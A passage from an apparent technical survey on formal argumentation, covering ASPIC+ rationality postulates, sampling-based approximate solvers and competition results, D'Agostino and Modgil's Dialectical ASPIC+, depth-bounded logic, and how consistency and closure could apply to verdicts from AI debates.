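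The right side can also lose a dialogue because it misses a reply. In an example from D'Agostino and Modgil, one agent asserts a. Its opponent answers that b is true and that a and b cannot both be true. The first agent could reply that a is true, so b must be false. If it doesn't see this reply, it is losing when the exchange stops, even though a belongs to an admissible extension of the framework built from everything the two have said. D'Agostino and Modgil mention that a "dialogue manager" could prompt the agents for arguments they can construct, but someone would still have to notice that such an argument exists.

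### Sampling and approximate solvers

Real frameworks are rarely single chains, so incomplete search may do much better in practice than these examples suggest. Thimm and Rienstra tested this in *Approximate Reasoning with ASPIC+ by Argument Sampling* with two programs that build only some of the arguments and then compute their grounded extension. ISAMP picks a random statement and tries to build an argument for it from randomly chosen rules, repeating this until it has 500 different arguments or has produced too many duplicates. DSAMP starts by building all the arguments for the query. For each one, it builds the attackers with probability 0.9, then repeats this step for every attacker it has built.

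Thimm and Rienstra had no real ASPIC+ knowledge bases, so they generated 5,400 at random, derived 1,920 from data on the attributes of 50 animals, and adapted 1,490 from a competition for logic solvers. Each had one yes-or-no query. ISAMP and DSAMP both matched the exact answer at least 99% of the time on every dataset. On the animal data, ISAMP averaged 456 milliseconds, compared with 1,881 for the fastest exact method. The gain was smaller on the random data, at 337 milliseconds compared with 476, and DSAMP was only slightly faster than exact search on the adapted problems. In *Approximate inference for assumption-based argumentation in AI*, Sun (2021) also found that approximation slightly reduced accuracy and shortened running times in a related formalism.

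These results are good, but they come mostly from problems that exact methods could also solve. All the programs, exact and approximate, solved between 98% and 100% of the instances within five minutes. Thimm and Rienstra could measure accuracy only where an exact method had finished, so their accuracy figures leave out the problems with no exact answer available, where a limited reasoner needs sampling most.

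Accuracy on single queries is also a poor measure of whether the postulates hold, because they concern how several conclusions fit together. If a knowledge base has just two defeasible assumptions, a and ¬a, they defeat each other, so neither should be accepted. When DSAMP is asked about a, it leaves out the attacker with probability 0.1 and then wrongly accepts a. It draws a new sample for ¬a and makes the corresponding mistake with the same probability, so it accepts both statements in 1% of such query pairs. Separate debates over related claims carry the same risk, because each debate explores its own partial framework.

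ISAMP can also violate non-interference because it samples from the whole knowledge base. Adding rules on an unrelated subject leaves fewer of its 500 places for relevant arguments, which can change the answer. DSAMP avoids this by working outwards from the query. One of the exact methods uses crash resistance as a shortcut, ignoring all rules that are not connected to the query by a chain of shared vocabulary.

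Matching the exact answer would not guarantee consistency here. Thimm and Rienstra use a minimal version of ASPIC+ that does not require the strict rules to be closed under transposition, so the consistency proof does not apply even when every argument is included.

The largest body of evidence on approximate reasoning comes from the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). Its entrants receive a finished abstract framework, so no arguments are missing and only the search is limited. The search can still be hard. Deciding whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension, for example, is complete for a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, in *ICCMA 2023*, describe a track that gave approximate solvers 60 seconds per problem, compared with 20 minutes in the main track. The organisers discarded wrong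 answers and ranked the solvers by the number of right ones.

Two simple designs won all nine contests in that track. Fargo-limited searches for an admissible set containing the query but stops at a fixed depth, so it can miss a set that exists. It correctly decided whether an argument belonged to some complete extension in 283 of 329 instances, compared with 220 for the runner-up. Harper++ computes little more than the grounded extension, and it came first in all four contests on sceptical acceptance, with 300 correct answers for preferred extensions.

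That score is less impressive because most of the known answers were no. Exact solvers had answered no in 271 of the 329 instances and yes in 32, and had not settled the other 26. A program that always answered no would have got 271 right, tying fargo-limited for second place and beating the other three entrants.

The 2025 competition used 322 frameworks and the same time limit, as Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner report in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*. All eight solvers scored between 284 and 306 on sceptical acceptance for preferred extensions, but scores ranged from 167 to 307 on sceptical acceptance for stable extensions. Success on one task is therefore a poor guide to success on another.

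None of these evaluations measures the postulates. An abstract framework has no conclusions or strict rules, so closure and consistency cannot be stated for it. In the main track, a solver that accepts an argument credulously has to supply an extension containing it, which could be checked for contradictions if the arguments had contents, but the approximate solvers return only a yes or a no. Thimm and Rienstra's data would allow a direct test, since their random knowledge bases contain at most 15 atomic statements. Querying each statement and its negation would take at most 30 queries per knowledge base and would show how often a sampler accepts both.

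## Keeping the postulates with only some of the arguments

In the car park example, a reasoner that had built P and Q but not Z accepted both that Tom's car was in the car park and that it wasn't. Anyone who saw both arguments would know that something was wrong with their premises, even without knowing which one to drop. In *A Rational Account of Classical Logic Argumentation for Real-World Agents* (2016), D'Agostino and Modgil made this a formal move, in which the contradiction counts as an objection to the premises behind it. They published a revised version with full proofs in 2018 and extended it to defeasible rules in 2020 as Dialectical ASPIC+.

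### Arguing from an opponent's premises

People often reason from premises they don't believe. D'Agostino and Modgil cite Galileo's dialogue on falling bodies, in which Simplicio argues that heavier bodies fall faster. Salviati derives a contradiction from Simplicio's premises without having to believe them.

In standard frameworks, whoever puts forward an argument is committed to all its premises, even those borrowed from an opponent. Theorists call this the foreign commitment problem. It affects the person who objected that her colleague's budget covers only one of his two conferences. Under restricted rebuttal, she had to claim that he would attend one of them. If a third person doubts that claim, she has to defend a prediction that she only borrowed from her opponent.

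D'Agostino and Modgil avoid this by defining an argument as a triple (Δ, Γ, α), where Δ contains the premises the speaker commits to, Γ contains the premises she supposes for the sake of argument, and α is a conclusion that follows from Δ and Γ together. The objector can commit to the budget, suppose that her colleague attends the first conference, and conclude that he will miss the second. Opponents can attack her commitments but not her suppositions. Nobody has to check whether the premises are consistent or whether the conclusion needs all of them.

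In D'Agostino and Modgil's Dialectical ASPIC+, an argument can contain defeasible steps as well as premises. To label an argument, we trace each branch back from the conclusion until we reach an ordinary premise or the result of a defeasible step, both of which are fallible. We mark that premise or result as committed or supposed, and leave axioms unlabelled.

The conclusion α can also be ⊥, a contradiction, in which case D'Agostino and Modgil call the argument a falsum argument. Most arguments attack by denying one of the opponent's commitments or by challenging a defeasible step behind it. A falsum argument attacks anyone committed to one of its suppositions, because it shows that those suppositions and the speaker's own commitments cannot all be true.

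Preferences decide whether most attacks succeed, but undercuts succeed under any ranking, as they do in standard ASPIC+. A falsum argument with no commitments, (∅, Γ, ⊥), also defeats everything it attacks, however the reasoner ranks it. It shows only that Γ is inconsistent, and D'Agostino and Modgil think it would be incoherent to reject it because of a preference. Nothing can defeat this argument, because it has no commitments to attack.

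Speakers may suppose only what the other side has committed to. When someone defending a set of arguments S puts forward Y, a challenger's argument X defeats Y relative to S if X defeats Y and every supposition of X is a commitment of some argument in S ∪ {Y}. The challenger can therefore combine premises from different arguments of the defender's, whereas the defender's reply may suppose only the commitments of X. This difference is deliberate, because the defender claims that S is coherent as a whole position, while the challenger needs only one objection that the defender cannot answer from S.

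With these changes, Dung's definitions of admissible, complete, preferred and grounded extensions still apply. Only the arguments without suppositions contribute to an extension's conclusions, since the conclusions of the other arguments are conditional.

Allowing suppositions also makes the grounded extension less cautious, as Modgil shows with another conference example. A delegate plans to attend conferences a, b and c, but attending both a and b would rule out c. She then learns that a and b clash, so she can't attend both. This should remove the objection to c. In standard ASPIC+, however, anyone answering the objection must argue either "she will attend b, so not a" or "she will attend a, so not b". These two arguments defeat each other, so neither enters the grounded extension and c stays out. In the dialectical version, the speaker only supposes that the delegate attends b, and is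 committed only to the timetable, which is an axiom. That argument can't be defeated, so it enters the grounded extension and defends c. In *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*, Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025) proved that, for classical logic with ranked premises, the grounded conclusions of the dialectical version strictly include those of the standard one.

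### Consistency

D'Agostino and Modgil do not require a reasoner to build every argument. Let 𝒜 be the set of arguments it has built. For consistency and closure, 𝒜 needs to meet three conditions:

- P1: if 𝒜 contains an argument, it also contains the sub-arguments. In classical logic, this means that 𝒜 contains ({β}, ∅, β) for every commitment β of an argument in 𝒜.
- P2: if 𝒜 contains (Δ, Γ, α), it also contains every (Δ′, Γ′, α) with Δ′ ∪ Γ′ = Δ ∪ Γ. In other words, the reasoner can relabel commitments as suppositions and the reverse.
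- P3: if 𝒜 contains (Δ, ∅, α) and (Γ, ∅, ¬α), it also contains (Δ ∪ Γ, ∅, ⊥). Two arguments with contradictory conclusions can be combined into a falsum argument. (The 2018 version is also satisfied if Δ or Γ alone yields a falsum argument.)

These conditions are enough to prove direct consistency. Suppose an admissible set E contained both X = (Δ, ∅, α) and Y = (Γ, ∅, ¬α).

1. By P3, the reasoner has (Δ ∪ Γ, ∅, ⊥).
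2. By P2, it also has F = (∅, Δ ∪ Γ, ⊥), which treats all the same premises as suppositions.
3. Every supposition of F is a commitment of X or Y, and both are in E, so a challenger may use F against E.
4. F has no commitments, so its attack succeeds under any ranking.
5. To be admissible, E would have to contain an argument that defeats F, but no such argument can exist. E is therefore not admissible.

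The same reasoning excludes any set that contains an unconditional argument for ⊥. It also excludes any set whose commitments the reasoner has shown to be inconsistent, even if those commitments are spread over many arguments.

In the car park example, p is the guess that Tom is at the office. A reasoner that has built P and Q can combine them into F = (∅, {p, p → q, p → ¬q}, ⊥). No admissible set can then contain both P and Q. The reasoner doesn't need X, Y or Z, the three arguments that standard ASPIC+ relies on here.

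F shows only that the three premises are inconsistent, while its relabelled versions determine which one to give up. As before, p ranks lowest and the reasoner uses the Elitist ranking. If the reasoner commits to the two conditionals and supposes p, the resulting falsum argument is not weaker than p, so it defeats p. If the reasoner instead commits to p and one conditional to attack the other conditional, the attack fails because p is the weakest premise. The grounded extension therefore contains the two conditionals but not p.

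| Arguments built | Standard ASPIC+ accepts | Dialectical version accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The three premises alone | p, p → q, p → ¬q | The same |
| P and Q added | The same, with q and ¬q | p → q, p → ¬q |
| Z added | p → q, p → ¬q, ¬p | The same |

The improvement is in the middle row, where the output of the dialectical version is already consistent without Z.

Consistency holds for all admissible sets, not just complete ones. This matters in dialogue because people usually stop once they have defended their claim, without accepting everything else their position could defend. D'Agostino and Modgil's 2020 paper overstates the contrast with ASPIC+ when it presents this as an advantage. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* also proves direct consistency for admissible sets, if conflict-free sets exclude all attacks between their members, even unsuccessful ones. But that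 proof still assumes a reasonable ranking and a full framework.

Consistency also holds under any preferences. For consistency, the 2016 version required that a falsum argument without commitments not be weaker than every one of its suppositions. In 2018, D'Agostino and Modgil dropped this requirement by stipulating that such an argument always succeeds.

Their definitions still give strange results under some rankings. Suppose a perverse ranking places every version of the car park falsum argument below each of the three premises. Only F, the version with no commitments, can then defeat anything, and a challenger can use F only against someone committed to all three premises. Any two premises can therefore be accepted together, which gives three complete extensions, each missing a different premise. All three are consistent, but there is no smallest one. The 2018 paper states that a unique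 grounded extension exists under any ranking, but its proof assumes that a falsum argument still succeeds after some of its suppositions become commitments, which is false under this ranking. The 2016 requirement would exclude this ranking.

### A weaker form of closure

D'Agostino and Modgil weaken the original closure postulate. If some of the accepted conclusions entail α, the reasoner must accept the argument for α from the premises behind those conclusions, but only if it has built that argument.

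The proof needs P1 but assumes nothing about preferences. Suppose all the commitments of a newly built argument X are already commitments of arguments in a complete extension E. Any argument that defeats X relative to E must target one of those commitments, so it also defeats the argument for that single commitment, which is in E. Since E defends its members, it must contain an argument that defeats the attacker, and this also defends X. A complete extension contains every argument it defends, so X is in E.

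In the middle row of the table, a reasoner without Z doesn't accept that Tom is not at the office, even though the two conditionals together entail it. The reasoner has withdrawn the guess that he is there but has no view on whether he is somewhere else. This violates closure as Caminada and Amgoud define it, but D'Agostino and Modgil's new postulate allows it.

The 2016 paper leaves out indirect consistency because closure and direct consistency guarantee it in the original theory, but that guarantee fails when closure is weakened. In the first row of the table, the reasoner accepts three premises that cannot all be true, yet it satisfies both direct consistency and weakened closure because it has not yet derived anything from them.

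The married bachelor problem can recur in the same way. A reasoner may conclude by default that John is married and that he is a bachelor, without ever considering whether he has a wife. It then hasn't built two arguments with formally contradictory conclusions, so P3 doesn't apply and the reasoner can accept both conclusions.

### Irrelevant premises

Dropping the checks on premises saves a lot of computation, but those checks were what kept irrelevant material from changing a verdict. D'Agostino and Modgil replace them with a fourth condition. Suppose 𝒜 contains (Γ, ∅, α), and some non-empty part Δ of Γ shares no vocabulary with α or with the rest of Γ. Then:

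- P4: 𝒜 also contains either (Δ, ∅, ⊥) or (Γ \ Δ, ∅, α).

If an argument from Γ to α has irrelevant premises Δ, the reasoner can either show that Δ is inconsistent or reach α without it. In classical logic, at least one of these arguments must exist. Suppose Δ were consistent and the other premises did not entail α. Then Δ would be true in some possible situation, and in another the other premises would be true and α false. Since Δ shares no vocabulary with the other premises or α, we could combine these into one situation in which all of Γ is true and α is false. But Γ entails α, so this is impossible. P4 also requires that a reasoner who can build the original argument can build one of the other two.

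This solves the problem of the coffee and the weather forecast. The conclusion that it will not rain can't be derived without premises, so P4 requires the reasoner to have an argument from the two contradictory coffee premises to ⊥. Relabelling turns both premises into suppositions, and the resulting argument defeats the one against rain. Nothing can defeat this new argument, so the forecast is in the grounded extension again, even though the disagreement about coffee is unresolved.

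P4 isn't enough when the irrelevant premise is consistent, as the premise about rain in Lima is in the shopkeeper example. Suppose a passer-by, who is less reliable than the shopkeeper, says the shop isn't open. Adding the unranked premise about Lima to the passer-by's report makes a longer argument that, under the Democratic ranking, is no longer weaker than the shopkeeper's. The longer argument then defeats the shopkeeper's argument, which leaves the grounded extension.

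P4 supplies the shorter argument, but the reasoner already had it, and having it doesn't remove the longer one, so the ranking itself has to change. For classical logic, D'Agostino and Modgil require that if one argument is weaker than another, adding irrelevant premises to the weaker one leaves it weaker. They also bring back the 2016 requirement on falsum arguments. The Elitist ranking meets both requirements.

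Dialectical ASPIC+ has one constraint for theories without defeasible rules and a stricter one for theories with them:

- Without defeasible rules, adding irrelevant material must never strengthen an argument.
- With defeasible rules, it must neither strengthen nor weaken an argument, so every comparison has to come out as it did before.

The difference arises because defeasible rules let attacks target the result of a defeasible step, and the reasoning behind that step may contain irrelevant material. If that material makes the target weaker, an attack that would otherwise fail could succeed. This cannot happen without defeasible rules, since attacks then target only single premises, which cannot contain irrelevant material.

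The stricter constraint excludes some natural rankings. If we judge an argument by its weakest element, adding a shaky premise about Lima makes the argument weaker, even though the conclusion doesn't depend on that premise. D'Agostino and Modgil believe that any ranking would be acceptable if the rules of proof kept irrelevant premises out of arguments, but they leave the proof for later. For classical logic, in *Extending Dialectical Classical Logic Argumentation with Unrestricted Rebut and Occam Razor Defeats* (2024), D'Agostino and Modgil let an opponent object that an argument uses redundant premises. They also allow attacks on deductively derived conclusions, and show that all the postulates still hold with looser constraints on preferences.

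### The proof of non-interference

The 2018 proof compares the framework built from a set of premises B₁ with the framework built from B₁ and an unrelated set B₂. It shows that if we take the complete extensions of the second framework and remove every argument that is not in the first, we get exactly the complete extensions of the first.

Most of the proof shows that no new objection from B₂ is unanswerable. Suppose an argument Y uses premises from both sets and defeats X, which uses only B₁. By P4, either the part of Y that comes from B₂ is inconsistent, or there is a shorter argument Y₁ that uses only the B₁ premises. In the first case, the defender can suppose Y's premises from B₂ and derive a contradiction from them, as in the coffee example. In the second, Y₁ must also be strong enough to defeat X, because if it were too weak, the constraint on preferences would make Y too weak as well.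 Any extension that accepts X in the first framework already has a reply to Y₁. That reply attacks a commitment of Y₁ that Y shares, so it defeats Y too.

Similar reasoning shows that B₂ cannot provide a new defence for a previously unacceptable argument. B₂ also cannot add new conclusions in the vocabulary of B₁, because P4 lets the reasoner remove the irrelevant premises from any argument for such a conclusion. Crash resistance then follows from non-interference, as it does in any non-trivial system.

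The proof also assumes that the resources available for reasoning about B₁ stay the same when B₂ is added. D'Agostino and Modgil use this assumption to justify defining the combined framework so that the reasoner builds exactly the same arguments from B₁ whether or not B₂ is present. The assumption excludes cases where irrelevant material uses up a limited reasoner's time, which is one of the most likely ways for such material to affect it. A program with a single fixed budget, such as Thimm and Rienstra's ISAMP, doesn't meet the assumption.

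### How much "fully rational" promises

D'Agostino and Modgil describe Dialectical ASPIC+ as "fully rational under resource bounds" and its demands on the reasoner as minimal. Both descriptions depend on the new definitions. A reasoner that has only looked at its premises and drawn no inferences can satisfy every revised postulate, even if those premises are inconsistent. The postulates guarantee that a reasoner properly uses the arguments it has built, but not that it has built enough of them.

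For classical logic, the 2018 paper gives a more informative result. It uses preferred subtheories, Gerhard Brewka's method for reasoning from inconsistent premises ranked in layers. We take as many premises from the top layer as we can without contradiction, then add as many as possible from the next layer, and so on. In the bounded version, we avoid only the contradictions the reasoner can derive. D'Agostino and Modgil prove that the sets of premises selected this way correspond exactly to the stable extensions of a dialectical framework. In the car park example, the two conditionals form the top layer. Adding p would produce a contradiction that even a weak reasoner can find, so the method leaves p out, which agrees with the middle row of the table.

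This theorem describes what a limited reasoner will end up accepting, but it assumes more than P1 to P4. The ranking must be Elitist and compare every pair of premises, and the framework must contain every argument that the reasoner's restricted rules of inference allow. The theorem therefore covers a reasoner that uses its limited powers of inference exhaustively, but not one that stops partway through its search.

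Taken literally, P2 requires 2ⁿ versions of an argument with n premises, since each premise can be labelled as a commitment or a supposition. D'Agostino and Modgil reply that relabelling requires no new reasoning, because the proof stays the same, and that in practice nobody would need to list all the versions. They leave finding the smallest list that preserves the postulates to future work. They suggest that for two arguments with contradictory conclusions, it may be enough to list the one falsum argument that turns all their commitments into suppositions.

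That is enough for direct consistency, since the proof uses no other relabelling. But in the car park example it would leave the reasoner with F alone. As with the perverse ranking, the reasoner could then accept any two of the three premises together, and the low rank of p would make no difference. It would still avoid contradicting itself, but it would have no reason to drop the guess about Tom rather than one of the conditionals. A useful shortcut therefore has to keep some of the mixed versions, which treat some premises as commitments and others as suppositions.

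The conditions also don't limit the work of evaluating arguments once a reasoner has built them. D'Agostino and Modgil note that checking whether one argument defeats another relative to a given set takes only polynomial time. Finding the extensions is a separate task, and the 2016 paper left its complexity for future work.

P3 looks like the least demanding of the conditions. Once a reasoner has derived both q and ¬q, combining their premises takes one more step, and in some proof systems that step needs no more inferential power than the original arguments did. D'Agostino and Modgil consider it obvious that real people who construct arguments with conflicting conclusions immediately recognise that their premises are inconsistent.

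This is plausible for one person with both arguments in view. It is less plausible when someone reaches the two conclusions months apart, or when different people or programs build the arguments and nobody compares them. P3 requires the contradiction to have consequences in all these cases. For example, Thimm and Rienstra's DSAMP can accept a and ¬a in separate queries. The sample it draws for each query may be consistent on its own, so P3 would help only if the program kept its arguments from the first query and checked them against those from the second.

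## Bounding the depth of inference

Conditions P1 to P4 can hold for a very small collection of arguments, so they don't measure how much a limited reasoner can infer. For propositional logic, D'Agostino and Modgil measure this with a proof system that gives every argument a depth. A reasoner's limit is a single number k, and its framework contains only arguments of depth k or less.

### Actual and virtual information

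The system rests on D'Agostino's (2015) distinction, in *An informational view of classical logic*, between information a reasoner actually has and "virtual" information, which it assumes temporarily to see what follows. *Depth-bounded Reasoning. Volume 1* (D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sudoku. Solares-Rojas (2025) explains in a review of the book that a player can safely write a number in ink when the grid leaves only one candidate, but needs a pencil and eraser when they have to try out a number and follow the consequences.

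The ink steps correspond to introduction and elimination rules, which build compound statements and take them apart. For example:

- From "A or B" and ¬A, infer B.
- From A → B and A, infer B.
- From A → B and ¬B, infer ¬A.
- From A, infer "A or B".

Two more rules deal with contradictions. One derives ⊥ from A and ¬A, and the other derives any formula from ⊥. None of these rules uses a temporary assumption. In textbook natural deduction, by contrast, the usual way to prove A → B is to assume A, derive B and drop the assumption.

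Some simple inferences require temporary assumptions. B follows from "A or B" and "¬A or B", but a reasoner that knows neither A nor ¬A can't apply either elimination rule. It needs the rule of bivalence, the only rule that uses virtual information. This rule splits a proof into two cases, one assuming some statement φ and the other assuming ¬φ. Any conclusion reached in both cases holds without either assumption. Here the reasoner splits on A and derives B in both cases.

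The depth of a proof is the greatest number of these splits nested inside one another. A depth-0 proof has none.

D'Agostino also gives a way to show that no depth-0 proof exists. Each statement is true, false or undetermined, according to what the reasoner knows. A combination of two undetermined statements may also be undetermined, or it may have a definite value. In the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of an unidentified animal, we can deny that it is both a mouse and a chipmunk, but not that it is a mouse and in the kitchen. Similarly, A → B can be true while A and B are both undetermined. A conclusion has a depth-0 proof exactly when it is true under every permitted assignment that makes the premises true, so a single counterexample shows that there is no such proof.

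### The cost of each level

Let n be the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion, counting repetitions. D'Agostino shows that a program can decide in O(n²) time whether a depth-0 proof exists, and in O(n^(k+2)) time whether a depth-k proof exists, provided that it splits only on statements that occur within the premises or conclusion. The exponent grows with depth because there are at most n statements to split on and each split leaves two problems one level shallower, so each extra level multiplies the work by roughly 2n. For 100 symbols, n^(k+2) is ten thousand at depth 0, a million at depth 1 and a hundred million at depth 2.

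The levels converge to full classical logic. If the premises and conclusion contain m atomic statements, m nested splits are enough to consider every combination of truth values, so any valid inference has a proof of depth m or less. But the running time is polynomial only if the depth bound k is fixed in advance, and letting k grow with m makes it exponential again.

The depth of an inference also depends on which statements the reasoner may split on. For example, we can replace a split on "B or C" with splits on B and then C, but this may add a level.

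### The car park again

Suppose a depth-0 reasoner starts from the guess that Tom is at the office (p) and the two conditionals about his car (p → q and p → ¬q). It can derive q and ¬q, and then ⊥. It can also build the arguments X and Y, each of which uses p and one conditional to deny the other.

At depth 0, the reasoner can't build Z, which concludes ¬p from the two conditionals alone, because without p it has nothing to apply them to. At depth 1, it can consider the cases p and ¬p separately. Assuming p gives q and ¬q, a contradiction from which ¬p follows, and assuming ¬p gives ¬p immediately. Both cases yield ¬p, so the reasoner can build Z.

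In this sense, Z requires more inferential capacity than the other arguments. Standard ASPIC+ needs a depth-1 argument to resolve a conflict already visible at depth 0, while the dialectical version can resolve it with the depth-0 falsum argument.

### Normal proofs

The proof system can also keep out irrelevant premises, such as the rain in Lima that interfered with the question of whether a shop was open. Suppose we know that the lights are off and that Lima is not dry. We can infer "the lights are off or Lima is dry", and combine this with "Lima is not dry" to infer "the lights are off" again. This proof uses both premises, but the one about Lima contributes nothing.

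Normal proofs exclude detours such as building "A or B" and then taking it apart. They contain no unused or repeated statements, they stop each branch as soon as it reaches a contradiction, and they split only on statements found in the premises or conclusion. The detour always breaks one of these restrictions, because either its result was already in the proof or the branch already contained a contradiction. Every provable conclusion still has a normal proof, though it may be deeper than a non-normal one.

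D'Agostino, Gabbay and Modgil, in *Normality, Non-contamination and Logical Depth in Classical Natural Deduction*, supply the underlying proof theory. If a set of premises in a normal proof shares no vocabulary with the rest of the argument, the proof must derive its conclusion from a contradiction, as when someone uses the coffee dispute to "prove" that it won't rain. Deleting the last step of each branch then leaves a proof of ⊥ of the same depth, as P4 requires. A reasoner that uses only normal proofs therefore no longer needs a ranking under which irrelevant premises never strengthen an argument, but its ranking of falsum arguments must still meet D'Agostino and Modgil's 2016 requirement.

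Normal proofs may still contain more premises than necessary. From p, p → r, p → q and r → ((p → q) → q), a proof of q can use all four premises, even though p and p → q are enough. The system allows this because the premises share vocabulary, and so it avoids the computationally demanding check that every premise is needed.

### Do the postulates hold at every depth?

D'Agostino and Modgil conclude that they do, because the arguments of depth k or less can satisfy all their conditions. Most of the conditions are easy to check, since single premises have depth 0 and relabelling commitments as suppositions leaves a proof unchanged. P3 is harder. It requires that two depth-k arguments with contradictory conclusions combine into a falsum argument that also has depth k. This works at depth 0, where we can write one list of steps after the other and add ⊥, but it can fail at greater depths under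 their definition.

In their proofs, the two branches created by a split never rejoin, and depth is the largest number of assumptions on any branch. Consider these eight premises:

- p → a, ¬p → a, p → (a → q), ¬p → (a → q)
- r → b, ¬r → b, r → (b → ¬q), ¬r → (b → ¬q)

Splitting on p derives q from the top row, and splitting on r derives ¬q from the bottom row, so both arguments have depth 1. Deriving ⊥ requires a split on r within each case of p, which takes depth 2. No single split on any other statement in the premises is enough. A depth-1 reasoner therefore has no falsum argument and can't build any other argument against the premises. All eight premises enter its grounded extension, along with both q and ¬q, so direct consistency fails.

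We can repair P3 by letting the branches rejoin. Once both cases of p have led to q, the reasoner records q and leaves the split. The split on r is then separate, so the contradiction has depth 1. Solares-Rojas notes that the 2024 book defines a weak and a strong version of depth, and that only the strong one can represent such unnested splits within one derivation. With suitable restrictions, both versions take polynomial time at any fixed depth. But the bound O(n^(k+2)) is for the weak version, so above depth 0 it doesn't apply to the strong version, which is the one that satisfies P3.

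The weak version also affects closure. D'Agostino shows that depths can add up when a reasoner chains inferences. If one conclusion is reached at depth j and a second is inferred from it at depth k, the second may need a proof of depth j + k. A depth-1 reasoner can therefore accept q but not something that follows from q at depth 1. The weakened closure postulate permits this because the reasoner hasn't built the longer argument.

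### Contradictions below the surface

Even at depth 0, where the proof of the postulates is sound, a reasoner can hold premises that cannot all be true. Keep the two conditionals about Tom's car and drop the guess that he is at the office. Let r now be the statement that he is online. When he isn't at the office he works online from home, which gives ¬p → r. But his home connection is down today, which gives ¬p → ¬r. The four premises are:

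{p → q, p → ¬q, ¬p → r, ¬p → ¬r}

Tom is either at the office or not, and both cases lead to a contradiction. A depth-1 reasoner finds the contradiction by splitting on p. A depth-0 reasoner can't find it, because all four conditionals can be true while p, q and r are undetermined.

The depth-0 reasoner therefore accepts all four premises. Like a reasoner that has drawn no inferences, it satisfies every bounded postulate, even if it has built every argument available at depth 0. Resource-bounded preferred subtheories also keep all four premises, since nothing at depth 0 rules any of them out.

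At depth 1, no admissible set contains all four premises. If the premises are equally strong, each of the four preferred extensions omits a different one, and the grounded extension contains none of the premises.

"No contradiction at depth k" is therefore a weaker claim than "consistent". D'Agostino acknowledges that his version of the principle of non-contradiction excludes only the inconsistencies that the agent can feasibly detect. For a set with m atomic statements, finding no contradiction at depth m does prove consistency, but the check takes too much computation when m is large. A check at a fixed depth takes polynomial time, so if one fixed depth worked for every set, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

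When a contradiction is hidden from a depth-0 reasoner, one benefit is that the reasoner can't derive arbitrary conclusions from it. If a contradiction does appear at depth 0, the reasoner can detect it in quadratic time, before relying on the premises.

### When one side reasons more deeply

D'Agostino and Modgil leave persuasion dialogues for future work, but their definitions show what can happen when the parties reason at different depths. Suppose Alice defends the four premises at depth 0 and Bob reasons at depth 1. Bob can suppose all four and derive ⊥, and once this falsum argument is in the framework, Alice's position is no longer admissible. Alice couldn't find the proof herself, but she can check it, since each case is a short list of depth-0 steps. In general, checking a finished proof takes time polynomial in its length.

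Bob could instead ask Alice whether Tom is at the office. Either answer adds a commitment that makes her position contradictory at depth 0. Questions can expose deeper contradictions in the same way. Under the weak version, each answer selects one branch of Bob's proof and removes at least one level, so a depth-k contradiction reaches depth 0 after at most k answers. This resembles the prime-counting debate, which follows one path through a large tree. But Alice can avoid this by saying that she doesn't know.

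If Alice can reason to a greater depth than Bob, she can defend a position with a contradiction too deep for him to derive, so he cannot expose it. Bob's own framework still satisfies the bounded postulates.

### First-order logic

D'Agostino, Costanza Larese and Modgil extended the system to "all" and "some" in the *Journal of Applied Logics* issue *Assertion and Proof* (2021). They drew on the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, who held that an inference does more than analyse its premises if it has to introduce new individuals. At depth 0, a proof can't name more individuals than the premises require us to consider. Naming more requires virtual information and adds depth.

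One of the paper's examples uses points joined by coloured arrows. Any two points joined by a red arrow are also joined by green arrows through a third point, and any two points joined by a green arrow are also joined by blue arrows through a third point. Ink spreads along blue arrows, so it must also spread along red ones. Understanding the premises takes four points, but tracing the ink along a red arrow takes five, and the paper's proof has depth 2.

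First-order logic as a whole is undecidable, but inference at each fixed depth is decidable. The 2021 paper states this result without proof and leaves open whether the time required is polynomial. Every valid inference has a proof at some depth, but no program can calculate in advance how much depth will be enough, because such a program would make first-order logic decidable.

### Depth as a measure of effort

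Some evidence suggests that people find case splits difficult. Baldi and D'Asaro (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Bounded Reasoners*, discuss a puzzle in which Anne, who is blonde, looks at Martha, who looks at Jane, who isn't blonde. Is a blonde child looking at a child who isn't blonde? About 80% of people in earlier research said this could not be determined. The answer is yes, and the proof has depth 1. If Martha is blonde, she is looking at Jane, and if Martha isn't blonde, Anne is looking at her.

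Baldi and D'Asaro gave 63 people one minute to answer a yes-or-no puzzle, and 40 wrongly answered no. They suggest that people under pressure reason at depth 0 and treat what they can't derive as false. The result fits this explanation, but the experiment used only one puzzle, with no similarly worded depth-0 puzzle for comparison, so the wording or the time limit could explain the errors.

Inferences of the same depth can also differ in how hard people find them. Inferring ¬A from A → B and ¬B takes one step at depth 0, as does inferring B from A → B and A, but people find the former harder. Baldi and D'Asaro account for this by treating some conditionals as rules that work only forwards, so that reasoning backwards requires a case split. This fits the evidence better but changes the logic. Depth also doesn't depend on a proof's length, so a thousand-step proof without case splits has depth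 0, while the puzzle about Martha has depth 1.

These findings are about people, and language models may have different difficulties. A model that writes out its reasoning can record both cases of a split and return to them later, so it may have no fixed depth limit. Its errors might depend more on proof length or on how many assumptions it must track at once, and depth measures only the number of assumptions. A fair test would give models problems of similar length and vocabulary but different depths, and compare error rates across depths.

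## When debate verdicts are consistent and closed

The rationality postulates apply to sets of conclusions, whereas an AI debate ends with a verdict on one claim. To apply them to debate, we need the verdict set, V, which contains every claim whose defender would win under a fixed protocol, judge and budget. Caminada and Amgoud's definitions carry over directly:

- Direct consistency: V never contains both a claim and its negation.
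- Closure: if strict rules lead from claims in V to another claim, V contains that claim too.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows from V by strict rules.

Non-interference would require that unrelated material not change these verdicts. A laboratory can run only some of the debates, so it sees a sample of V. It can still test closure by running a debate on a claim that follows from two claims that won earlier debates.

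A single debate cannot violate direct consistency, because it is a zero-sum game. If Alice says Tom's car is in the car park and Bob says it isn't, only one of them can win. Contradictions arise across debates. Suppose three separate debates establish that Tom is at the office, that his car is in the car park whenever he is at the office, and that his car is not in the car park. No two of these claims contradict each other, but they cannot all be true.

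### What a lost debate means

Suppose Alice defends a claim and loses. The laboratory could conclude that the claim is false, that nobody has established it, or only that Alice debated badly. The postulates mean something different in each case.

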